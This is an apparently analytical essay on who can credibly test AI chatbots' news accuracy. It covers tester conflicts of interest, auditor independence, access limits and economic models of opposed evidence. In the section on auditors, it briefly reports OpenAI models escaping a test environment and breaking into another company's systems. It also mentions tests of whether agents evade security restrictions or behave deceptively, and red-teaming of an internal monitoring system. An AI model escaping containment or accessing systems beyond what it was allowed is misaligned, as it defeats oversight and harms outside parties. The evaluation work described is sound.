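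The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if the relevant links offered nothing but false information, so one good link was enough for a page to pass. The chatbots failed less often despite this lenient rule for search, but with only 30 questions, the size of the difference is uncertain.

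The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, mainly because of Bing's. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google's appeared for all but three and were mostly right. Google still objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links. A tester's interests can influence both the choice of questions and the definition of a failure.

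The choice of questions may also have helped the chatbots. Abu-Fadel cites separate research in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Well-known propaganda is therefore probably easier for a chatbot to reject than the small, new mistakes that the Stanford researchers planted in their questions.

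NewsGuard, whose business the next section examines, had published a much worse result a year earlier, so it has published both favorable and unfavorable results about chatbots. According to the EBU, NewsGuard found in that earlier work that chatbots had stopped declining to answer questions about false claims in the news, and that their rate of false information had nearly doubled. NPR had less at stake in the propaganda test than in the EBU study, because the propaganda test did not cover how chatbots treated NPR's own journalism. NPR's willingness to publish good news about chatbots is evidence against a simple hostility to AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how NPR's journalists would mark an answer that misquoted NPR.

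## Are AI companies and professional auditors less conflicted?

An AI company that tests its own assistant wants it to do well. Professional auditors and commercial raters don't sell the assistant, but they need to keep their own customers.

### Developers that test their own models

A developer evaluation can mislead people even when every number in it is correct, because the company chooses which numbers to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a large example on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

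The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests, which covered 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found the site had let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model in private and withhold the poor scores. Meta had as many as 27 versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose that a company enters 27 versions that are equally good, and that chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its best version to score about

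2.0 × 10 = 20 points

more than it deserves. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one is genuine, and votes cast after the release should slowly correct the rest. But a company that enters one version gets no such head start. Newsrooms that published only their worst results would mislead readers by the same arithmetic, in the other direction.

The large companies also collected more data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19% and 20% of everything visitors typed and voted on, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) together received about 30%. Companies can train on this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. This training can evidently make a model better at pleasing Arena visitors,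 but it may do little for people who use the model for something else.

Singh and colleagues were not neutral either. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that the site was showing their model to visitors less often than rival models. They disclose both facts. Cohere's position helped it find the problem, much as a broadcaster notices an invented quote under its own name. It also gave Cohere a reason to recommend changes that would bring it more data. The number of hidden versions is a matter of record, but Cohere has an interest in how the site divides its data among companies, which is a question of fairness.

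Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, as OpenAI does with HealthBench, and they don't all choose the same ones. A company whose assistant is accurate but rarely credits its sources can publish a test of accuracy and leave attribution out.

Some tests are nonetheless possible only from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three: whether a developer's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by the AI agents its own staff use, whether those agents can get around their security restrictions, and whether a model shows behaviour such as deception at any stage of its development, including stages that outsiders never see. In news, a developer could put the same questions to the old and new versions of an assistant before releasing the new one, or sample real conversations to estimate how often ordinary users get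 an invented link. Google could also have found out how much of Gemini's poor sourcing came from the instruction in the broadcasters' prompts, which the broadcasters couldn't tell.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

An outside auditor has less to lose from a bad result than the developer does. But if the developer picks and pays the auditor, a harsh auditor may not get hired again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state's environmental regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

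Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in air and waste water, and send the readings to the plant and the regulator. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify an auditor for false reports. Yet plants under this system said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, was estimated to cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

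The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it got.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
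4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The comparison shows what the auditors there reported when they did not know their work might be checked.

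Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, the rechecks found 56% of readings within legal limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80%.

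Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement in reporting did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, presumably because the regulator would now hear about them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. They think the changes depended on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and with rechecks alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also found some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reports further in the second year.

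The work of Gujarat's auditors was easier to check than a chatbot audit, because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number. Physicians and journalists often disagree about whether an answer has a serious fault, so a bonus for matching the second rater would partly reward auditors for guessing that rater's opinion. Rechecks should work better for faults that leave little room for opinion, such as altered quotes and dead links.

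The Gujarat recheck, unlike the one in the EBU study, used outsiders and a random sample of readings, so it could also reveal faults that the first auditor had left out.

AI evaluation today resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluations of the leading developers typically happen when the company opts in or commissions them. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. The paper compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

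Personal ties may matter as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that many evaluators share professional and social circles with developers' staff and have similar ideas about which AI risks are important. An evaluator who shares those circles and ideas might not think to check whether a chatbot credited the right newspaper.

Even an evaluator that the developer invites inside depends on the access it gets. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. In an earlier, more successful visit, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of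 Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, which black-box tests like the broadcasters' could not have found.

### NewsGuard, a rater with products to sell

A commercial rater may profit from a test's result even if it takes no money from the company it tests. NewsGuard, which worked with NPR on the propaganda test, audits chatbots and also sells ratings of how reliable news sites are. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show those ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It has also launched its own news chatbot, which competes with the products it audits. The chatbot uses only sources that NewsGuard has rated as reliable and will share revenue with their publishers, according to the Pew Research Center.

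In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *POLITICO* of how seven chatbots answered questions about the American midterm elections. They looked for citations of 12 websites, six on the left and six on the right, that resemble local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

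The percentages for each chatbot correspond to 24 answers apiece:

| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Claude and Copilot differ by only one answer, so most of the ranking means little. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the answers were independent.

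The audit's design closely fits NewsGuard's commercial interest, because it counts answers that cite a dubious source without a warning, and NewsGuard sells such warnings. The prompts involved the 12 partisan sites, so the 48% is probably higher than the rate for questions voters ordinarily ask. The audit also didn't measure whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently. NewsGuard could have measured something less convenient for its business, such as how often the sites' claims were false.

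The counts are harder to dismiss because anyone can see which links an answer contains, and in some cases others have established who owns the sites. The *Juneau Independent*, a local newspaper in Alaska, had already reported which political groups were behind two of the publications covering the state's Senate race. A month after the audit, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers were picking up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. That supports NewsGuard's result for ChatGPT, although Gemini did worse in NewsGuard's audit than NPR's report suggests. The difference may be because NPR looked at sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races.

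The audit could also have provoked a complaint of political bias, because left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the gap does not necessarily reflect bias in the chatbots.

Forum AI, another commercial evaluator and the company behind NewsBench, uses named experts as raters. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure than anonymous raters. That may well protect against a client who wants a verdict changed, but it would do less to counter a view that the experts' whole profession shares, because holding that view wouldn't hurt their reputations.

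### New independence rules for AI evaluators

Most recent proposals try to protect evaluators from the companies they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a waiting period for people moving between the AI industry and auditing, in either direction, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of its authors work at organisations that already evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work if audits became routine.

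In September, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues proposed terms for them. In these assessments, outside evaluators get access like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they look bad, and the evaluator would say whether a removal affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for them.

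The November paper by Kalkar and colleagues describes the arrangement closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. They discuss independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The law would make developers pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. They would have to write down their questions and methods before testing, and record and justify any later change.

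Who runs the fund matters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That might get a fund started sooner. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep both the companies and the evaluators out of their fund's governance, but most of the institutions their plan needs don't exist yet.

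The laws passed so far are weaker. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law requires the developer to "annually retain a third party", in the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will share the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat, where the formal safeguards did little. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

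The Illinois audits also have little to do with the faults that broadcasters complain about. They concern catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that invented quotes from union leaders would not affect the result. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus and want evaluations to cover everyday harms as well. If lawmakers followed that advice, newspapers and broadcasters would be natural candidates to help, and whoever assigned the work would have to deal with their conflicts of interest.

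### Would the rules catch a tester with a stake against the developer?

For the most part they would not. The concern was evaluators who are too close to the developer, and most of the rules are meant to detect such ties.

| Rule | Tester who gains from a good result | Tester who gains from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody evaluates a company in which they or close family hold shares | Caught, if the stake is in shares | Missed |
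| Auditors disclose financial relationships | Caught | A licensing deal is caught; a lawsuit may not be |
| People wait before moving between the AI industry and auditing | Caught | Missed, if they come from a newsroom |
| The developer pays but does not choose | Largely removes the incentive | Makes no difference |
| Pay does not depend on the result | Caught | Caught only if the gain is part of the audit fee |
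| Evaluators have no interest in a particular outcome | Caught | Caught, if anyone can detect it |

A publisher that is suing OpenAI could pass the first, third and fourth tests easily. It owns no shares in the company, its reporters have never worked there, and OpenAI did not choose it. It would look more independent on these measures than METR, which has worked inside OpenAI's offices, even though a damning result might help the publisher in court.

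Kalkar and colleagues would forbid extra pay both for a favourable result and for finding more failures. But their rule covers what the evaluator earns from the audit, so NewsGuard could accept a flat fee and still sell more subscriptions after an alarming report. The ban on selling advice to the company under evaluation would not prevent this either, because NewsGuard sells its browser extension to the chatbot's users.

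Only the last rule in the table clearly applies to a hostile tester. Kalkar and colleagues say that no evaluator should have "an interest in securing a particular outcome", and they count institutional incentives and ideological commitments as interests, as well as money. Evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance. Read strictly, the rule would disqualify almost every affected institution, since a broadcaster whose name appears on an invented quote cares about the result. It would also disqualify developers from evaluating their own systems, and perhaps contractors who hope for more work.

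Yet the same paper calls for evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where an AI system is used, sometimes from the affected community. One of its examples is an accessibility test with disabled people on the team. Disabled people notice when a product doesn't work for them partly because they have a stake in whether it does. The two demands are compatible if the affected people contribute knowledge while somebody else controls the assignment, the scoring and the report. Under that arrangement, a broadcaster could supply questions and explain its sources, but it could not run the whole study the way the EBU's members did.

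Enforcement is also difficult because a commitment to a cause often leaves no record, unlike shares and fees. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to measure political or ideological conflicts. A developer's right to object would help in obvious cases, such as if the administrator assigned OpenAI a newspaper that was suing it. But OpenAI would find it harder to prove that a retired editor with no financial interest had already made up their mind.

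The proposed rules apply only to formal audits. The EBU and NewsGuard tested public chatbots, which took no licence or inside access, so the rules would not have required them to declare their interests before publishing. A disclosure rule that covered them would have to make testers state what they stand to gain from any result, including through lawsuits, licensing talks, competing products and campaigns for new laws.

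## What access do affected institutions need, and who controls it?

Anyone with a free account can show that ChatGPT has misquoted an article, by saving the answer and comparing it with the original. But only OpenAI holds the records a tester would need to find out how many other people received the same misquotation, or whether the company trained its model on the article.

### What each level of access can show

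| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | That an answer misquoted an article or lacked a link | How often users meet the fault |
| Programming interface | How often the fault occurs across thousands of chosen questions | Whether the public app behaves the same way |
| Retrieval records | Whether the assistant missed the right page, or found it and distorted it | Why the model distorted it |
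| Usage logs | What people ask, and how often they get a faulty answer | Whether they believed it |
| Training data | Whether the developer trained on a particular work | How much the work affected a given answer |
| Model internals | Which processes inside the model contributed to an error | How many users the error reached |

A programming interface lets software send questions directly to a model. It made the Canadian audit cheap and let the researchers switch off web search. But it can hide information that testers need. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Stanford test, reports that the Gemini models returned redirect links, which software could not trace to the pages behind them.

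Records of what an AI tool retrieved would help an institution tell a company what to fix. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) had partial records when they tested AI tools for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?*, because the tools listed the documents they had found. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the faulty answers from LexisNexis's tool, but to only 20% of those from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool. The Westlaw tool more often found useful documents but misinterpreted them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its faulty answers. The researchers still couldn't see which passages had reached the model, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether a tool had failed to retrieve a key fact or had retrieved it and not used it.

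Without usage logs, an error rate applies only to the questions in the test. If a tenth of people's news questions were as hard as the EBU study's trade war question (48% of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing) and the rest were as easy as its World Cup question (9%), the overall rate would be

0.1 × 48% + 0.9 × 9% ≈ 13%.

If six in ten were hard, the figure would be 32%. Only the companies know the real mix. A company could do the count itself and let an outsider check its method, without handing over private conversations.

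None of the news organisations described so far could search a developer's training data, and they are unlikely to get that access without a court order. They have to use a model's answers to infer what it learned, as the Canadian researchers did when accuracy fell for stories published after each model's cutoff date.

An affected institution rarely needs access to model internals. Internals might help explain why ChatGPT named Francis as pope when its source named Leo, but a broadcaster can prove the error without knowing the cause. The embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose would also give evaluators access to a developer's staff, documents and live systems, and to any further information they requested unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse. The proposal focuses on how AI companies use AI internally, but a similar arrangement could cover usage logs and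 retrieval records, which would be more useful to a newspaper.

### Crawler blocks and licences

Content owners control their own material, which other testers don't. A publisher can state in a file called robots.txt which automated programs may read its pages, but the file is only a request that a program can ignore.

Many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally try to block AI assistants. According to the EBU, they removed the blocks before collecting answers and restored them afterwards. The 45% figure therefore applies to assistants that had permission to read the broadcasters' sites. This was a sensible way to learn how assistants treat journalism they can read, but it doesn't show what the BBC's audience gets while the block is in place. Even with the blocks removed, the assistants may not have had access to every page, because a search index can take time to add pages it previously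 left out.

A content owner could ask assistants the same questions with the block on and then off to measure how the block changes the answers. The EBU study reported results only with the blocks lifted, so it doesn't provide this comparison. The owner could also correct an article at a known time and measure how long assistants keep repeating the error. Outside testers can't run either experiment without the owner's help.

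Blocking an AI product can greatly change how often it uses a publisher's work. IPPR, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI products in October and November 2025. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini never used the BBC as a source, while the AI summaries above Google's search results used it in 52.5% of answers. The summaries appeared for only 61 of the questions, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, explains that publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results, but could not do the same for the summaries.

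The BBC also made up 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers, even though it blocks Perplexity's crawler. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt, but it has also worked with outside crawling companies, and it says it has changed its agreements so that those companies respect the file too. Suzgun and colleagues cite a report that one request for Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok or its developer. A publisher that searches its server records for AI crawlers could easily miss such visits.

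Suzgun and colleagues think crawling rules and licences probably help explain why Grok cited the BBC so much more than Claude did, although they could not prove it. A test that rewarded citing the BBC would penalise an assistant for respecting the BBC's wishes.

The effect of licences is harder to isolate. The *Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI, and IPPR found it in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. But it was also Gemini's most common source, appearing in 53% of its answers, so ChatGPT might have relied on it without a deal. A licence doesn't guarantee proper credit either, as the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s results in the Tow Center's test showed. Testers should report whether each product had a licence and whether a block was in force, because a difference in either could give two publishers different results from the same test on the same day.

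### When a vendor can refuse

OpenAI could not keep the broadcasters from testing ChatGPT, because anyone can use it. Vendors of specialist tools have more control over who can use them.

In early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling AI research tools to lawyers and making strong claims about the tools' accuracy. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and publicly registered them in advance, which guarded against choosing questions to suit the results.

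Stanford researchers asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to its main Westlaw tool, which was then available only to law firms. Thomson Reuters refused, so they tested another of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of how-to guides and similar material. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer 62% of the questions and answered 18% accurately, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

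Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong tool, Ask Practical Law AI. One of their test questions wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, and the tool accepted the mistake. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker tried the question on the Westlaw tool, it corrected the mistake. The objection was fair, but the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters had refused to give them access to the Westlaw tool.

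Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. Its *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use* says this happened in the days before publication, after the company was offered an advance copy, but the researchers say they got access after first releasing their results. They tested the Westlaw tool in late May 2024. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, more than twice the share for Ask Practical Law AI. But a third of its answers contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, about twice the rate of the other two legal tools. Neither the substitute product nor Lambert's single question had been a good guide to the tool's performance.

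LexisNexis's tool did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. The company disputed the researchers' broad definition of a hallucination and released a new version in late April 2024, just after they had finished testing the old one. The figures for all three tools now describe past performance.

Vendors have also declined invitations to be tested. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, published its first report on legal tools in February 2025. LexisNexis opted out, and some other vendors said they hadn't known about it. Vals responded by publicly inviting vendors to join later rounds, as LawSites' *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate* (2025) describes.

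The next report, in October 2025, used 200 questions about American law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists the products tested as Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, with all the market leaders missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

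vLex may have had a good reason, but readers can't check it without the results. If vendors can withdraw after testing, those with poor scores have the most reason to do so, and the published scores will make the market look better than it is. The finding that AI tools were more accurate than lawyers applies to three smaller vendors and ChatGPT, and says nothing about the three largest platforms. Vals could ask vendors to commit before testing starts and name any that later withdraw.

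### Control of the design and control of the infrastructure

The Stanford researchers chose their own questions and criteria but at first could not get the product they wanted to test. In the framework of Adan and colleagues, they had authority over the design but lacked part of the authority over the infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and model access that a test depends on. The two kinds of authority give four possible positions:

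| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

A "constrained" evaluator here is one that makes its own decisions but has limited resources. A resource counts as fully the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. A foundation grant usually meets this condition, while free credits from an AI company count only partly as the evaluator's own.

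Adan and colleagues' framework fits newsrooms well, although they did not study them. The BBC sets its own questions, pays its own raters and owns its archive, but it reaches the assistants through accounts that the AI companies can close and products they can change. This puts it in roughly the same position as Lelapa AI, a South African company that designed its own evaluation but ran it on free credits from Microsoft. Adan and colleagues class Lelapa's position as constrained independence and its actual independence as partial.

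Smaller members of the EBU had less control over the joint study. They asked the assistants the questions and rated the answers themselves, but the central project team set the core questions and the criteria.

A small-language publisher could easily end up with neither kind of authority. Suppose a Kiswahili newspaper joins an international test, and its partners ask it to translate questions and check answers while they run the models. The newspaper gets its name on the report, but it has no say in what counts as a serious fault and can't repeat the test when an assistant changes. Kenya's AI safety institute was in a similar position in the joint exercises with other governments' institutes, where the lead institute set the scoring method and ran even the tasks that Kenya had written.

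The scoring method matters a great deal for such a publisher. In that exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and usually disagreed most on answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated scoring, the cheapest method, was therefore least reliable in languages where a small publisher might need it most.

Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that the newspaper could ask for before it joins:

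- It leads at least one part of the test, including the scoring.
- It has its own access to the assistants, on written terms that last for several years.
- Somebody checks the automated scorer against human raters in Kiswahili.
- It may publish separately and keep using the questions it helped to write.

Money would not secure all of this. Canada is rich, but the reports on the joint exercises don't record it running any models either. The evidence that infrastructure matters is also weaker than it looks. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so they would almost have to rate an evaluator without infrastructure as less independent.

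### Terms of service and legal protection

LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, so Magesh and colleagues pasted every question into the tool by hand. Such a rule keeps tests small, though it doesn't forbid them.

AI companies give some researchers free access, on conditions the companies set. Adan and colleagues examined the programmes that African projects had used and found that none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher who will need to reapply next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company, even if nobody asks for changes to a report.

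Testers can also lose their accounts or face legal threats, as has happened to some groups that monitor social media. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbour" for people who evaluate AI, in which a company promises not to punish testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Charnock and colleagues want legal protections in place before an embedded assessment starts.

A newspaper that is suing an AI company would be a hard case, because it could use the same answers from the company's system as both research and evidence. The company might argue that the newspaper was not testing in good faith. But a safe harbour that excluded everyone who stood to gain from finding faults would exclude most affected institutions. It would work better if eligibility depended on conduct, such as whether the testers protected users' data and avoided damaging the service. If the newspaper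 disclosed the lawsuit, readers could weigh its motives for themselves.

### Products that change without notice

LexisNexis's tool began to give different answers while Magesh and colleagues were testing it. They couldn't tell whether the company had changed the underlying model or its own software. A company can also change the search index or the ranking of pages while keeping the same model, so a fixed model name doesn't solve this problem. In the EBU study, Copilot and Perplexity didn't let free users choose a model, so the broadcasters could record only that they had used the default.

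A tester can repeat a small set of questions throughout the study to detect sudden changes. But every question sent to a company's product gives the company a copy of that question. The company could fix those errors without fixing the weakness behind them, or the questions could end up in training data. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their dataset from publication to give later testers questions that models were less likely to have memorised. This doesn't protect the questions from the companies whose products have already received them.

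### Who can afford to test

Checking answers usually takes far longer than generating them. Some answers in the EBU study took several hours to check, but even at one hour each, 2,709 answers would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. A freelance journalist checking 100 answers at that speed would need two and a half weeks, probably unpaid.

Freelancers also lack the content owner's main advantage. They can't lift a crawler block on a newspaper's website or check its server records for crawlers, because the newspaper controls both.

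The law firm Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of more than $2 billion, ran its own tests of the AI tool Harvey but published no results. Magesh and colleagues warn that if only rich organisations can evaluate these tools, everyone else will have to rely on those organisations or on the vendors.

Small groups can still do useful work if they find people to do the checking. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages for testing how well models recognise sentiment. They had no outside funding and used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer native speakers. AfroBench, a test that covers 64 African languages, has a smaller version that others can run more cheaply. Freelancers could share one set of questions and split the checking, but they would still need publishers' help to test what happens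 when a block is lifted.

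## Can parties with opposed interests correct one another?

A publisher suing an AI company benefits from showing the system's flawed answers, while the company benefits from showing its sound ones. Someone who trusts neither side might still learn the truth by hearing both, since each has a reason to present what the other leaves out. Economists have worked out when this is likely to succeed, and several courts have recently weighed tests of AI systems by owners of the reused work against developers' objections.

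### When interested parties reveal what they know

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

Sometimes interested parties reveal the truth even without an opponent to correct them. Suppose several companies sell news assistants with error rates between 5% and 50%, and each can prove its own rate. A suspicious reader assumes that any company that stays silent has the average error rate of the silent group. The company with the 5% rate therefore gains by publishing. That makes the remaining companies look worse, so the next best one publishes too, and this continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

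Nothing like this has happened with news assistants, and the EBU had to ask AI companies to publish regular figures. The argument assumes that readers know a company has a figure, know what the company wants, and take its silence as a sign that the figure is bad, but few people who ask a chatbot about the news think that way.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that opposition between the parties can make up for a reader's naivety. Their result requires that somebody who would prefer the truth holds the evidence to correct any wrong conclusion the reader is about to draw. That is a demanding condition, and having many testers doesn't guarantee it. All 22 broadcasters in the EBU study stood to gain from tighter rules for AI companies, so none of them had much reason to look for evidence in the companies' favour.

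The assumption about forgery matters too, because anybody can fake a screenshot of a chatbot. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models evidence whose cost depends on how the party presenting it behaved. In that model, evidence that nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice, even when it is available. Readers of chatbot tests can probably manage with evidence that is merely hard to fake, such as a link to an answer stored on the company's own servers.

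### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral investigator

Someone has to find evidence before anyone can reveal it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies who will make that effort.

A hypothetical editor warns readers against an assistant if the only evidence found is unfavourable, recommends it if the only evidence found is favourable, and says nothing if there is both or neither. The editor can't see how hard anyone has searched, so investigators' pay can depend only on the editor's decision. An investigator spends effort worth 1 unit on each search, which succeeds 30% of the time.

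A neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the editor acts. One search gives a 30% chance of that. Searching on both sides gives

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%,

because if both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and earn nothing. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so it is worth doing only for a reward of at least 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3 units. The editor should then expect to pay 0.42 × 8.3 ≈ 3.5 units for work that costs 2.

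Suppose the editor instead pays one advocate for a warning and another for a recommendation. Each has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of success, so each will be willing to search if the reward is 1 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.8 units. The editor can expect to pay 2 units in total, which is what the work costs.

The contrast is sharper when evidence is easy to find. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, a neutral investigator has a 60% chance of a reward after one search but only 48% after two. No reward, however large, would then motivate a second search, and an investigator who found evidence on both sides would do better to hide the evidence for one of them. In a later model, *Partisan Advocates*, pay can depend on the information provided as well as on the decision, and partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

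Academic researchers resemble the neutral investigator to the extent that their careers depend on striking results, because a finding that an assistant is good in some ways and bad in others attracts little attention. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for the search, whatever it finds. Advocacy also works less well when one side is much richer. In the example, both advocates have the same chance of success, but a freelance journalist who challenges OpenAI can afford far fewer searches, so the evidence will favour the company.

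### Two hundred answers, shown selectively

Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers, 60 of them flawed. The publisher shows only the 60 flawed answers, and the company shows only the other 140. A reader who has seen nothing else can combine the two sets and get the correct rate of flawed answers, 60 ÷ 200 = 30%, although neither side tried to be fair.

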